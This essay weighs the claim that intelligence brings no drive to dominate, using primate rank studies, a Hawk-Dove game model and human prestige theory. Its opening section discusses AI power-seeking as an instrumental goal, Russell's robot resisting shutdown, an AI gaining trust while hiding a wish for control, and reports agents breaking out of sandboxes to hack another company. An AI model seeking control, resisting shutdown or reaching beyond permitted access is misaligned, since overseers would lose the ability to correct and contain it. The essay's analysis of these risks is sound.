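# Dominance and prestige hierarchies as evidence about status-seeking and power-seeking in AI

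## The claim that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate

Most social animals live in hierarchies, in which some members of a group eat first, mate more often or have more say in where the group goes. People form hierarchies too, and psychologists distinguish two ways of rising in them. One is dominance, which means frightening others into giving way. The other is prestige, which means having skill or knowledge that others value, so that they give way willingly.

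These hierarchies matter to the debate over what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would do. A common worry is that machines more intelligent than humans would rule them, just as humans, the most intelligent animals, rule the others. Critics answer that the wish to rule does not come from intelligence.

In September 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in the Scientific American opinion piece *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence by itself no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not determine what the goal is. They argue that animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction and built the matching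 instincts into their nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

Zador and LeCun cite elephants and orangutans, both very intelligent, as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

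The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case four years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), which accuses writers of AI disaster stories of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker argues that natural selection produced despots in one species of primate. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he adds that human reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but that a designed system need not have those goals. He says it could "just as easily" resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to cook themselves for people to eat.

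Pinker argues from the definition of "intelligence", whereas Zador and LeCun argue from biology. The definition shows that a very intelligent system with no wish to dominate is possible, but not that such a system is as easy to build as any other, which is what Pinker claims with "just as easily". If goals are separate from intelligence, a system's intelligence is also no reason to expect it to have good goals.

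### What the argument needs

The argument rests on four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

- **The drive to dominate is a product of evolution.** Comparisons between species, and between the sexes within a species, can test this.
- **Within a species, greater competence does not produce dominance.** The relevant studies follow an animal's rank after it gains a useful skill, or ask who comes to lead human groups and how.
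- **AI systems do not share the history that gave animals the drive.** This depends on how developers train the systems, and on what the trained systems then do.
- **An agent without the drive makes no bid for control.** Mathematical models of goal-directed agents bear on this, as do tests of real AI agents.

The case for an evolved drive is good, but Zador and LeCun's examples do not quite fit LeCun's later version of it. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said that only social species have a built-in wish to dominate, submit or gain status in another way, and that orangutans lack it because they are not social. But in the 2019 article, the male elephants do the fighting, although they live in looser groups than the females, and some male orangutans fight too. Those cases point to competition for mates as much as to social life. Either way,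 the examples support the narrower conclusion that an animal can be very intelligent without seeking dominance.

The premise about competence is weaker. The 2019 article says that people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us", and LeCun has often repeated the point. In 2023, according to Business Insider, he told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and gave Albert Einstein as an example. But the article also says that in the evolution of our primate ancestors intelligence "was key to social dominance". If that is right, competence helped produce dominance in at least one lineage, the one most often used as a guide to AI.

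The claim that clever people do not want to rule is also different from the claim that they do not in fact rule. The journalist Billy Perrigo drew this distinction when he interviewed LeCun for TIME in early 2024. LeCun said that the desire to dominate "is not correlated with intelligence at all". Perrigo replied that it is correlated with domination, since people with the urge are the ones who end up in power. Neither offered data. If both were right, ambition and ability would vary separately and ambition would strongly affect who rules, but that would leave open what happens when one individual has plenty of both.

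The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has defended a related view, that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate with someone, and only weakly from skill at abstract reasoning. He points out that physicists are not running the world. A reader replied that even if extreme power does not go to the most intelligent, intelligence may still be a strong input alongside charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. The reader's argument is stronger, because if several traits matter at once, we would expect only a weak link between intelligence and power at the very top.

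A study of leaders by the psychologist John Antonakis, reported by Scientific American and quoted on Slashdot, found that ratings of their effectiveness rose with IQ up to about 120, well above average, and then fell. The study measured how others judged people who already led, so it cannot show who becomes a leader or whether anyone leads by fear. LeCun also said in the Fridman interview that IQ works as a rough measure for people because they "come in relatively uniform form". The difference between a clever person and an average one may therefore be a poor guide, for either side of the argument, to the difference between a person and a far more capable machine.

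Animals can tell us little about the last premise, since they all have evolved drives and can't show what an agent without them would do. The main objection is that control is useful for almost any goal, so an agent might seek it without any drive to dominate. Soon after the article appeared, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun replied that such derived goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and again cited orangutans.

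In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's view that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay with leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may well be right, and his account fits the claim that the agents had no urge to dominate. If he is right, agents without such an urge can still break into systems they aren't authorized to enter.

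### Terms

Arguments on this subject often slide between wanting rank, having it and wanting control. The terms below keep those apart.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | An individual's position in a group's order of precedence or influence, however the individual gained it | At a family dinner, everyone waits for the grandmother to start eating |
| Dominance | Rank that someone holds through force, threats or the power to withhold what others need | Children leave the swing when the school bully walks up |
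| Prestige | Rank that others grant freely, usually because they value someone's skill or knowledge | Neighbours ask the best gardener in the street when to prune, and do as she says |
| Deference | Giving way to another's wishes or judgment, from fear or from respect | A cook changes a recipe because the head chef frowned at it |
| Competence advantage | Being better than others at tasks that matter to the group | One member of a hiking party can read a map |
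| Status-seeking | Trying to raise one's rank, by either route | An employee lobbies for a grander job title with the same pay and duties |
| Power-seeking | Trying to gain control over resources, options or other agents, whatever anyone thinks of one's rank | A flatmate arranges to be the only one with the password to the shared bank account |
| Levelling | Joint action by group members to check or remove someone who tries to dominate them | Members of a choir vote out a bullying chairman |

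Another distinction is between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with another goal. For example, two people might stand for chair of a residents' committee, one because she loves being chair and the other because she wants the roof mended and thinks the chair can get it done. They may campaign in exactly the same way, so a neighbour watching them could not tell which is which. But if the landlord mends the roof, the second candidate loses interest, while the first carries on.

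LeCun used this difference in the 2019 exchange. Russell's example was a robot that resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. LeCun answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself. His answer works for a task with a clear end, but less well for an open-ended one, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, where more control always helps a little.

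Zador, LeCun and Pinker mostly discuss dominance as a final goal, something an animal enjoys or fights for by instinct, while most fear of an AI takeover is about control as an instrumental goal. An agent could seek control without caring about rank, and might prefer to do so unnoticed. Someone could therefore accept everything the 2019 article says about elephants and still worry about AI.

### How developers train a language-model agent

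A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Developers then train it on good answers written by experts, and after that they use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a numerical reward more likely. In an interview with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), LeCun says that at this stage the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system adjusts its parameters to favour the good ones. A machine can do the checking when the output is a computer program or a mathematical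 proof. To turn the model into an agent, developers give it tools, such as a web browser, and let it act over many steps, seeing the result of each step before it takes the next.

Nothing in this procedure resembles a contest for mates, and no stage of it requires the model to outrank anyone, so to that extent the premise about AI's different history is correct. But the procedure complicates the other half of the claim, that people decide what AI systems want. LeCun told Perrigo that "we set their goals". Developers set the text and the rewards, training then keeps whatever parameters score well, and nobody writes the resulting goals in by hand.

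LeCun accepts part of this. He told Fridman that critics who call language models uncontrollable are right, but he has confidence in a different design, "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to complete objectives that people give it, within fixed limits. TechSpot quotes him as saying that these limits, which include submission to humans, would be "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives". According to Futurism, he has also said that AI assistants will "have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". The argument has changed considerably since 2019, from the claim that AI would lack a drive to dominate by default to the claim that engineers will install an opposite drive and that it will work. The animal evidence has no bearing on whether they can do this.

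### Three predictions

If AI systems become much more capable than people at most tasks, they might take control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, thinks this is likely enough to plan for. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient will not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He proposed instead giving them something like a maternal instinct, because a baby can steer a mother who is far more capable than it is. TechSpot reports that LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. The two men disagree about the danger, but both want developers to build in a motive that protects people.

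Another prediction is that people defer to AI freely, without being threatened. A doctor might begin to follow a system's diagnoses because she finds they are usually better than her own, and a company might let an agent choose its suppliers because the agent's choices save money. If Patel is right that power comes from authority and trust, a capable system would more naturally acquire power this way than by threats, and this looks much more like prestige than dominance.

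LeCun predicts that AI will have no interest in rank and will stay in whatever position people give it. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes his image of a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member", who is smarter than the boss and content not to be boss. He compared scientists' relationship with AI to an adviser's with a doctoral student, telling Manyika that "we will still be their boss". He noted that the comparison fails in one respect, because a doctoral student is supposed to become independent eventually.

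These predictions answer somewhat different questions, and more than one could come true. Whether an AI wants rank is a fact about the AI, while whether people freely defer to it depends largely on those people. A system with no interest in rank could still acquire a great deal of influence because it gives good advice. A system that wanted control could gain influence the same way, by being useful and agreeable for as long as it needed people's trust. The two would look alike from the outside for some time. Better evidence would come from what an agent does when its task is over or when someone tries to revoke one of its permissions, and from whether the people who follow its advice could still stop doing so.

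## Rank among monkeys and apes, and what a useful skill changes

The argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate rests partly on the claim that the most competent members of a species do not end up dominant. Primatologists have tested this claim fairly directly. Some have compared monkeys' ranks with their scores on learning tasks. Others have taught one monkey, usually low-ranking, a skill that feeds the whole group, and recorded how the rest then treated it. The results are easier to interpret with some idea of why animals have ranks.

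### Why animals settle into ranks

A model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how ranks prevent fights. Economists call the game Chicken, and biologists call it Hawk-Dove. Two animals meet at a piece of food. Each can play hawk, claiming the food and fighting for it if necessary, or dove, giving way. The table gives one animal's payoff for each combination, in arbitrary units.

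| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **It plays hawk** | −10 | 5 |
| **It plays dove** | −2 | 0 |

A fight is the worst result for both animals, so each does best by playing the opposite of what the other plays. An animal facing a hawk loses 2 if it plays dove and 10 if it plays hawk, while an animal facing a dove gains 5 if it plays hawk and nothing if it plays dove. Choosing correctly is difficult because neither knows what the other will do.

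Suppose there are no ranks and each animal plays hawk with probability *p*. Playing hawk against such an opponent earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p* on average, and playing dove earns −2*p*. If hawk earned more, animals would play it more often, and the extra fights would lower its average. If dove earned more, the reverse would happen. The two earn the same when 5 − 15*p* = −2*p*, which gives *p* = 5/13, or about 38%. Each animal then averages −10/13, or about −0.77, per meeting. Animals fight in only about 15% of meetings, but they lose more in those fights than they gain from all their other meetings.

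Now suppose one animal always plays hawk, the other always plays dove, and both know it. The dominant animal gets 5 and the subordinate −2, so the pair averages 1.5 and never fights. The subordinate does worse than the −0.77 it would average without ranks. But as long as the dominant animal keeps playing hawk, giving way is the subordinate's best choice, whether or not it respects the other, because if it fought, both would get −10.

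Chicken, which researchers have also given to reinforcement-learning agents, has two settled orders of this kind, one with each animal on top, and the payoffs favour neither. Any difference that both animals notice and interpret the same way can determine which order they settle into, such as size, the result of their last fight or their mothers' rank. Skill at finding food is not in the table, and would affect rank only if it reduced the skilled animal's losses from fighting or led others to expect that animal to stand its ground. Fighting would be worth trying for the subordinate in the example only if its loss from a fight were less than 2.

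Wild primates behave roughly as the model predicts. *Social rank overrides environmental and community fluctuations in determining meat access*, a study of female chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, suggests that rank may reduce fighting because the dominant female gets the food before a conflict starts. Monkeys also know how other members of their group rank against one another. In *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013) played wild females recordings that simulated a quarrel between two group members. The females looked for longer when a subordinate seemed to be attacking a dominant animal than when the dominant animal seemed to be the attacker, as is usual.

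### What decides who ranks above whom

Size and fighting ability affect rank, especially among males, and so do recent wins and losses. In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win its next one, even against a stranger, and one that has just lost is more likely to lose again. These winner and loser effects can turn a small difference, or luck, into a lasting hierarchy.

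Female rhesus macaques get their rank almost entirely from their mothers. According to *Monkey's Social Roles Predict Their Affective Reactivity*, a daughter ranks just below her mother, and the youngest daughter ranks above her older sisters, so even a very young female ranks high if her mother does. Males leave the group when they mature and have to earn a rank elsewhere. Female vervet monkeys also inherit rank from their mothers, although *Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition* notes that in some populations the hierarchy is shallower and also depends on other social relationships.

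*Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* reports that high-ranking female chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania reproduce more quickly and keep a steadier weight, probably because they forage in areas with more food.

Male chimpanzees depend heavily on allies. Frans de Waal described the best-known case in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), after watching the colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. Yeroen, an older male, lost the top position to Luit and then began to support a younger male, Nikkie. Together they displaced Luit, whom neither could dominate alone. Nikkie took first place but could not have held it without Yeroen, who also benefited from the arrangement. In 1980 the alliance broke down and Luit regained the top position. Some weeks later Yeroen and Nikkie attacked him together, and he died of his wounds. Wild males form similar alliances. At Gombe, Figan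 became the top male in the early 1970s with the support of his brother Faben.

An alliance changes the payoffs in Chicken, because an animal with a partner loses less in a fight and its opponent loses more. Two weaker males can therefore defeat the strongest one. People act together in this way to remove bullies, but Yeroen and Nikkie did it to make one of themselves the alpha male.

Mike, another Gombe chimpanzee, rose mostly by bluff. Jane Goodall described his rise in *In the Shadow of Man* (1971). In 1963 he was near the bottom of the male hierarchy. Male chimpanzees intimidate one another by charging about with their hair on end, dragging branches and throwing rocks. Mike began to charge while knocking empty kerosene cans from Goodall's camp along the ground ahead of him. Other males fled the tremendous noise, then came back to him with gestures of submission. Within months he was the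 top-ranking male. Goodall's team eventually took the cans away, but he kept his position for about six years, as one would expect if a hierarchy can outlast whatever established it.

Goodall thought that Mike's use of the cans showed unusual intelligence. If so, his case is good evidence for Zador and LeCun's own remark that intelligence was "key to social dominance" among our primate ancestors. But Mike was clever at frightening other chimpanzees, and Yeroen at choosing whom to support. Neither case shows what happens to an animal that is better than its companions at a task that benefits them, such as getting food.

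### Whether clever animals rank higher

Giving many animals a standard set of problems can show whether the high-ranking ones do better. The Primate Cognition Test Battery has physical tasks, such as remembering where food is or judging quantities, and social ones, such as following someone's gaze. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reviewed what affects scores on such tests. Studies of olive baboons, long-tailed macaques, ring-tailed lemurs and ruffed lemurs found no effect of social rank on performance in the battery.

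These tests could easily miss a moderate effect, though, because researchers seldom have many primates to work with and the scores are noisy. Schubiger and colleagues note that when tamarins repeated the tasks in another battery, their scores correlated only weakly between sessions. Chimpanzees were more consistent when researchers retested them after two years.

Gullstrand, Claidière and Fagot (2024), in *Cognitive flexibility and sociality in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)*, had far more data on each animal. Their 18 baboons lived together in an enclosure in France and could walk into computerised booths whenever they liked. On the screen, a baboon had to choose a shape by a rule, such as "touch the green one", and the rule changed once it was choosing correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers counted how often each baboon kept following the old rule and how many trials it needed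 to learn the new one. They ranked the baboons by observing which ones displaced others from the booths. Neither measure was significantly related to rank.

With only 18 animals, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The researchers calculated that their analysis had about a 43% chance of detecting an effect of rank on errors and a 17% chance of detecting one on learning speed. The study therefore rules out only a very strong link between rank and flexible thinking in this group.

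Gullstrand and colleagues did find that baboons with more connections in the group's social network made fewer errors and learned faster, and they suggest that flexible thinking helps baboons manage their relationships. But practice could also explain the result. The researchers inferred the network from which baboons used neighbouring booths at the same time, so a baboon that often went to the booths could look well connected and also get more practice. The five baboons with the fewest usable sessions had the five lowest scores for connectedness, and four of those five were old. The analysis allowed for age, but with so few animals it is hard to separate the effects of age, practice and social life.

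A null result can also come from a task that no animal learns. In *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task*, Martina, Cowlishaw and Carter (2020) offered wild chacma baboons in Namibia two piles of maize dyed different colours, one of which was bitter. Rank made no difference to how well the baboons learned to avoid the bitter pile, but none of them showed any sign of learning to. The study took place during a drought, and the baboons ate both piles.

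#### Which causes which

Even a clear correlation between rank and ability would not show which causes the other. Martina and colleagues give reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation. High-ranking animals may eat better when young and can work at a problem without interruption, while low-ranking ones may need to be cleverer, like the subordinate baboons that run ahead to reach food before a dominant one does.

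To separate cause from effect, researchers have to measure ability before the animals have ranks. Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018) did this in *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus*. They taught 149 pheasant chicks which of two covered wells held a mealworm, released them, and caught some of the males again as adults. The chicks that had learned best did not go on to hold higher ranks. But the adult males' learning was related to their most recent rank, even though the researchers tested them away from their rivals. This suggests rank affects learning. The evidence is thin, since the researchers recaptured only 11 of the males they had raised, and pheasants are only distantly related to monkeys.

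Langley and colleagues also describe cases in which an animal's performance changed after its rank did. Crab-eating macaques made fewer errors after they fell in rank, perhaps because high rank had been stressful. Mice that became subordinate instead got worse at spatial learning.

Low-ranking animals may also hide what they know. Drea and Wallen (1999), in *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups*, trained a colony of 55 rhesus monkeys to separate on command into high-status and low-status families. They then tested the monkeys on problems in which one colour meant food, sometimes with the two groups together and sometimes with them apart. Monkeys from high-status families did well either way, but those from low-status families did well only when the others were absent, whichever condition came first. They had learned which colour was right but did not act on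 it in front of higher-ranking monkeys. Aggression was rare during the tests, so they were probably holding back voluntarily.

In the game of Chicken, holding back is the sensible choice for an animal that will lose the food anyway. This is a serious problem for researchers, because a test of high- and low-ranking animals together partly measures rank. If Drea and Wallen had tested the monkeys only as a whole colony, they would have concluded that high-ranking monkeys were cleverer.

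### Teaching a monkey to feed the group

Experimenters can avoid much of this by choosing the skilled animal themselves. Stammbach (1988), in *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, worked with a captive colony of long-tailed macaques in which every member could already get food by pulling a single lever. He then divided the colony into subgroups and trained one lower-ranking member of a subgroup to pull three levers in the right order, which released food for the others as well. He trained eight specialists, one after another.

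At first, high-ranking monkeys chased the specialist away from the food. They did this less over the trials, and the specialist soon let them sit near it. Some learned to anticipate the specialist and followed it to the levers or even got there first. When Stammbach watched the monkeys with the apparatus switched off, they still groomed the specialist more and stayed closer to it. In most of the pairs whose relationship changed, those that had gained more food changed more.

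Most of the group did not start treating the specialist as an important animal in every respect. All the changes that Stammbach had predicted appeared in only 7 of 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey, a count that excludes relationships with only some of the changes.

Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, ran an experiment with two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. In each group, they let one low-ranking female open a container of food for everyone and measured grooming over the next hour. She began to receive more grooming relative to what she gave. The researchers then added a second container that a different low-ranking female could open. The second female also began to receive relatively more grooming, and the first lost part of her gain.

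Biological market theory had predicted this. It treats animals as traders who exchange services such as grooming, tolerance and help, at rates that depend on supply and demand. Earlier studies had found that when a group has fewer newborns, female primates groom a mother for longer before she lets them handle her infant. *Supply and Demand Determine the Market Value of Access to Infants* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2013) applied the same idea to golden snub-nosed monkeys in China. The vervet experiment is stronger evidence than a seasonal comparison because the researchers changed the supply themselves.

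Accounts differ on how much less grooming the original provider received once she had a competitor. *Monkey economy works* (2009), a release from the Dutch agency that funded the research, reported that the group groomed her half as often. Ronald Noë, who co-led the project, writes on his page *Vervet monkeys* that her grooming ratio fell halfway back towards its original level. That would leave her better off than before the experiment, which agrees with the published finding that she lost only part of her gain.

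A skill can even make dominant animals give way. In a later experiment, Fruteau, van Damme and Noë (2013) trained a low-ranking female in each of three groups to open a container only when every monkey that outranked her was outside an imaginary circle around it. The dominant monkeys, as the researchers report in *Vervet monkey solve a multi-player 'forbidden-circle' game by queuing to learn restraint*, discovered by trial and error that they had to stay outside, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranking. Once they all stayed outside from the start, she opened the container almost immediately.

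A dominant vervet normally gains by driving a subordinate away from food. Here it gained nothing, because the subordinate was the only monkey that could open the container. This changed what was worth doing at the container, but the monkeys' other dealings stayed the same.

Dominant animals are sometimes slow to learn restraint. In *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* (2021), Schwing, Meaux and colleagues gave pairs of kea, large New Zealand parrots, a box that opened only if two birds pulled chains at the same time. The dominant birds guarded the box so keenly that all 136 early trials failed. Cooperation began only after the researchers put the box in front of 16 adults at once, too many for one bird to keep away. After that, the high-ranking birds let others handle the chains.

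#### Whether the provider's rank changes

Grooming and tolerance benefit a monkey without necessarily raising its rank. Stammbach still described his specialists as subordinates after high-ranking monkeys had begun to chase them less. In *What you have, not who you know*, Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024) measured rank itself, before and during a similar experiment. They trained one middle-ranking female in a captive group of 169 rhesus macaques to pull a lever on a food box, which she did once a day for four weeks. The lever did nothing, and a staff member opened the box by remote control, but to the monkeys the trained female appeared to be providing the food.

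She ranked 43rd of the 83 adults before the experiment and 43rd during it. The hierarchy as a whole hardly moved. Her daily life changed a good deal, though, and part of the change was for the worse:

| Recorded over four weeks | Before | While she provided food |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming received | 12 | 22 |
| Grooming received minus grooming given | 4 | 18 |
| Aggression received | 10 | 36 |
| Bared-teeth signals of submission received | 0 | 7 |
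| Huddling with others | 48 | 14 |

The evidence for a change in her grooming balance is weaker than Blersch and colleagues report. They describe the change as just significant, at *p* = 0.048, but that figure corresponds to a one-sided test. The two-sided test they used for their other comparisons gives about 0.10. The rise in aggression is much clearer, and more of the aggression came from monkeys that outranked her.

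They offer two explanations for the aggression. Higher-ranking monkeys may have been reasserting their rank because control of the food had made her more powerful, or they may have been fighting over the food while she happened to be next to it. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because the number of submission signals she received rose from none to seven. Rhesus macaques give these signals sparingly, and mostly to powerful animals, so some lower-ranking monkeys may have begun to treat her as more important than her rank.

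This result comes from one rhesus female in one group over one month. Rhesus females inherit their ranks, so skill is unlikely to raise them. To rise, she would have had to get past whole families that supported one another. A male chimpanzee with the same box might do better. Still, in the best direct measurement available, controlling a popular food did not change her rank and brought her more attacks.

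### Prestige or trade

The providers' gains look a little like prestige, since the other monkeys groomed them more without fearing them. They also look like a trade for food. The vervets' response to a competing provider doesn't show which explanation is right, because people also pay less attention to an expert when another becomes available. A better test is whether the special treatment continues after the provider stops supplying food.

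O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, ran an experiment on that question. They trained one adult male in each of three groups, one in a zoo and two in the wild, to work a lever on a box that released peanuts. They locked the lever whenever another baboon tried it. In the wild groups, the trained male pulled the lever ten times a day. The first nine pulls released about 100 grams each, and the tenth released 1.3 kilograms at once, enough for many baboons to share. The researchers observed how the others behaved towards him before the box was introduced, while it was there and after it was removed.

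While the box was there, the females who lived with the male groomed him ten times as much and were four times as aggressive near him, apparently because they were competing for access. The more a female had eaten from the box, the more her behaviour changed. Within two weeks after the box was removed, grooming and aggression had returned to their earlier levels. Other males in the party ate plenty of peanuts but did not change their behaviour towards him.

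O'Hearn and colleagues conclude that the females responded to what the male provided and did not judge him to be competent. The females stopped favouring him once the box was gone, which they should not have done if they thought he was a skilled forager. This is good evidence against a broad judgment of competence but weaker evidence against a narrow one, because a female who believed only that he was good with that box would also have had no reason to groom him without it. The difference matters little in practice, since a reputation that lasts only while the male is providing peanuts gives him little influence over anything else.

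Natural skill does not seem to win male Guinea baboons much favour either. The German Primate Center's *When meat doesn't matter* (2026) describes a nine-year study in Senegal, also led by O'Hearn, that covered 109 occasions when baboons ate meat. Males who caught or shared more meat did not have more females in their units, and females did not stay with them longer. Females got 41% of their meat from sources other than their own male, and sometimes caught it themselves. In market terms, a male's hunting is worth less to a female who can get meat elsewhere.

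An experiment with ring-tailed lemurs comes closer to prestige. Blersch and colleagues report that lemurs that others had often seen solving a new foraging task received more grooming and became more central in their group. This may mean that lemurs notice and value skill. But they did not necessarily defer to the skilled animal, and deference is part of what makes prestige a kind of rank.

#### Whom they copy

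If monkeys and apes had prestige in the human sense, we would expect them to prefer learning from skilled individuals. Researchers have tested for this by showing animals two ways of doing the same thing, demonstrated by different individuals, and seeing whose way they adopt.

*Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees* (Horner, Proctor and colleagues, 2010) found that captive chimpanzees preferred to copy an older, high-ranking individual. Age and rank went together, so the result does not show that skill was the attraction, despite the word "prestige" in the title. *Low-status chimps revealed as trendsetters* (Science News, 2017) reports the opposite result from another experiment with captive chimpanzees, in which low-ranking animals were better than alpha males at spreading a rewarding behaviour that researchers had taught them. The lead researcher told Inverse that chimpanzees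 watching an alpha male were very likely too nervous to copy him well. They took longer and made more mistakes, although most of them learned in the end. If he is right, dominance hindered learning by causing fear, whereas respect helped the same animals learn.

The vervet evidence is mixed as well. Canteloup, Hoppitt and van de Waal (2020), in *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment*, gave two wild groups eight boxes of apple that a monkey could open by lifting a door or pulling a drawer. They trained no demonstrators, and recorded every attempt and which monkeys saw it. In both groups a top-ranking animal was the first to succeed. Monkeys tended to learn the technique they watched, and higher-ranking monkeys influenced them more than lower-ranking ones did. Age, sex and kinship made no detectable difference.

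This analysis measured the effect of each observation separately, because a monkey might influence others more by performing more often or being watched more. It found that vervets also gave more weight to what a high-ranking monkey did once they had seen it. But an earlier experiment, which Canteloup and colleagues cite, found that wild vervets did not prefer to copy a high-ranking female over a low-ranking one.

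Copying high-ranking animals also reverses the order found in prestige, where skill leads to rank. A few findings do fit that order. Canteloup and colleagues mention capuchins that copied older individuals with better techniques for opening fruit, and male vervets, though not females, that copied whichever male got the larger reward. O'Hearn and colleagues cite studies in which chimpanzees preferred to cooperate with partners who had succeeded before. So some primates can tell who is good at something and make use of it. That would be enough to make a skilled animal a popular teacher or partner, but not to give it first access to food or a say in where the group goes.

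## How people gain prestige by being worth learning from

Baboons favoured a male that could open a food box, but stopped within two weeks of losing the box. People's respect for skill lasts longer. A good hunter or surgeon can keep it for years, and others may also want her opinion on unrelated matters. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained this with an "information goods" theory, which holds that prestige evolved because people depend heavily on learning from one another. Nobody can take a hunter's knowledge of tracking by force, the way a dominant baboon can take food from a subordinate, so a learner has to offer something in return.

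### How copying turns into deference

In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) theorise that once our ancestors could copy one another in detail, natural selection favoured people who compared others' skills and preferred to learn from the most skilled. For example, a girl who learned from the best hunter in camp would bring home more meat than one who learned from an average hunter.

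Learners then had to compete for the company of skilled people, and according to the theory they get it by showing deference. They help the hunter cut a canoe, bring him gifts, praise him in public and give way to him in conversation. In return he lets them stay close enough to watch, and may teach them.

Everyone else can see who gets this treatment, so a newcomer who can't tell a skilled hunter from a lucky one can look at whom the others watch, help and imitate, and learn from that person first. Henrich and colleagues call these signs "prestige cues". Because people act on them, someone's prestige can keep growing without anyone checking that person's skill again.

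Learners also copy more than they need to. Henrich and colleagues imagine a hunter who sets out early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. A learner can't tell which of these habits matter, so she copies most of them. This would explain why prestigious people have influence outside their expertise. In Fijian villages, people who considered someone the best yam grower were seven times as willing to learn about yams from that person, and two to three times as willing to learn about fishing and medicinal plants. The results for fishing and medicinal plants held even after researchers accounted for how much the villagers thought the person knew about those subjects.

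Psychologists disagree about how far this influence spreads across domains. In one experiment, bystanders watched one adult and ignored another in front of three- and four-year-olds. Henrich and colleagues report that when the bystanders had watched an adult use an object, children were 13 times as likely to copy how she used a different object, and four times as likely to copy her choice of food or drink. In their review *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) interpret the same experiment as evidence that children followed the adult only in the domain where they had seen her draw attention. On either interpretation, her influence was much stronger within that domain.

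The idea that learners offer help and deference in exchange for access to experts has the least direct support. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a study of four-person student projects, in which students who thought they lacked expertise gave more help to those they considered experts. But they knew of no research on whether learners try to stay physically near prestigious people. They also point out that when many people seek access to the same expert, each has little chance of learning anything, so deference may not be worthwhile.

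### Telling prestige from dominance

The theory predicts that people will treat a prestigious person quite differently from a dominant one. The table combines these predictions with later accounts from *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) and another paper called *The Evolution of Prestige* (Lee and Yamamoto, 2023).

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Others keep away | Others come close and stay |
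| Gaze | They avoid staring | They watch openly |
| Imitation | They comply, with no special reason to copy | They copy the person's habits and opinions as well as the skill |
| How the person behaves | Demands deference and keeps rivals down | Shares with the group |
| How the rank ends | Others stop believing that the person can or will hurt them | The skill fades, or people stop valuing it |

The Melting Asphalt essay *Social Status* explains that subordinates look away from dominant people, but not prestigious ones, because a stare can threaten a dominant person. However, when Cheng and colleagues (2013) tracked the eyes of observers watching videos of group discussions, the observers looked more at both dominant and prestigious people. This shows that both kinds of rank attract attention, but someone watching a video can stare at a dominant person without risk, so the experiment can't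 show whether subordinates in the same room would look away.

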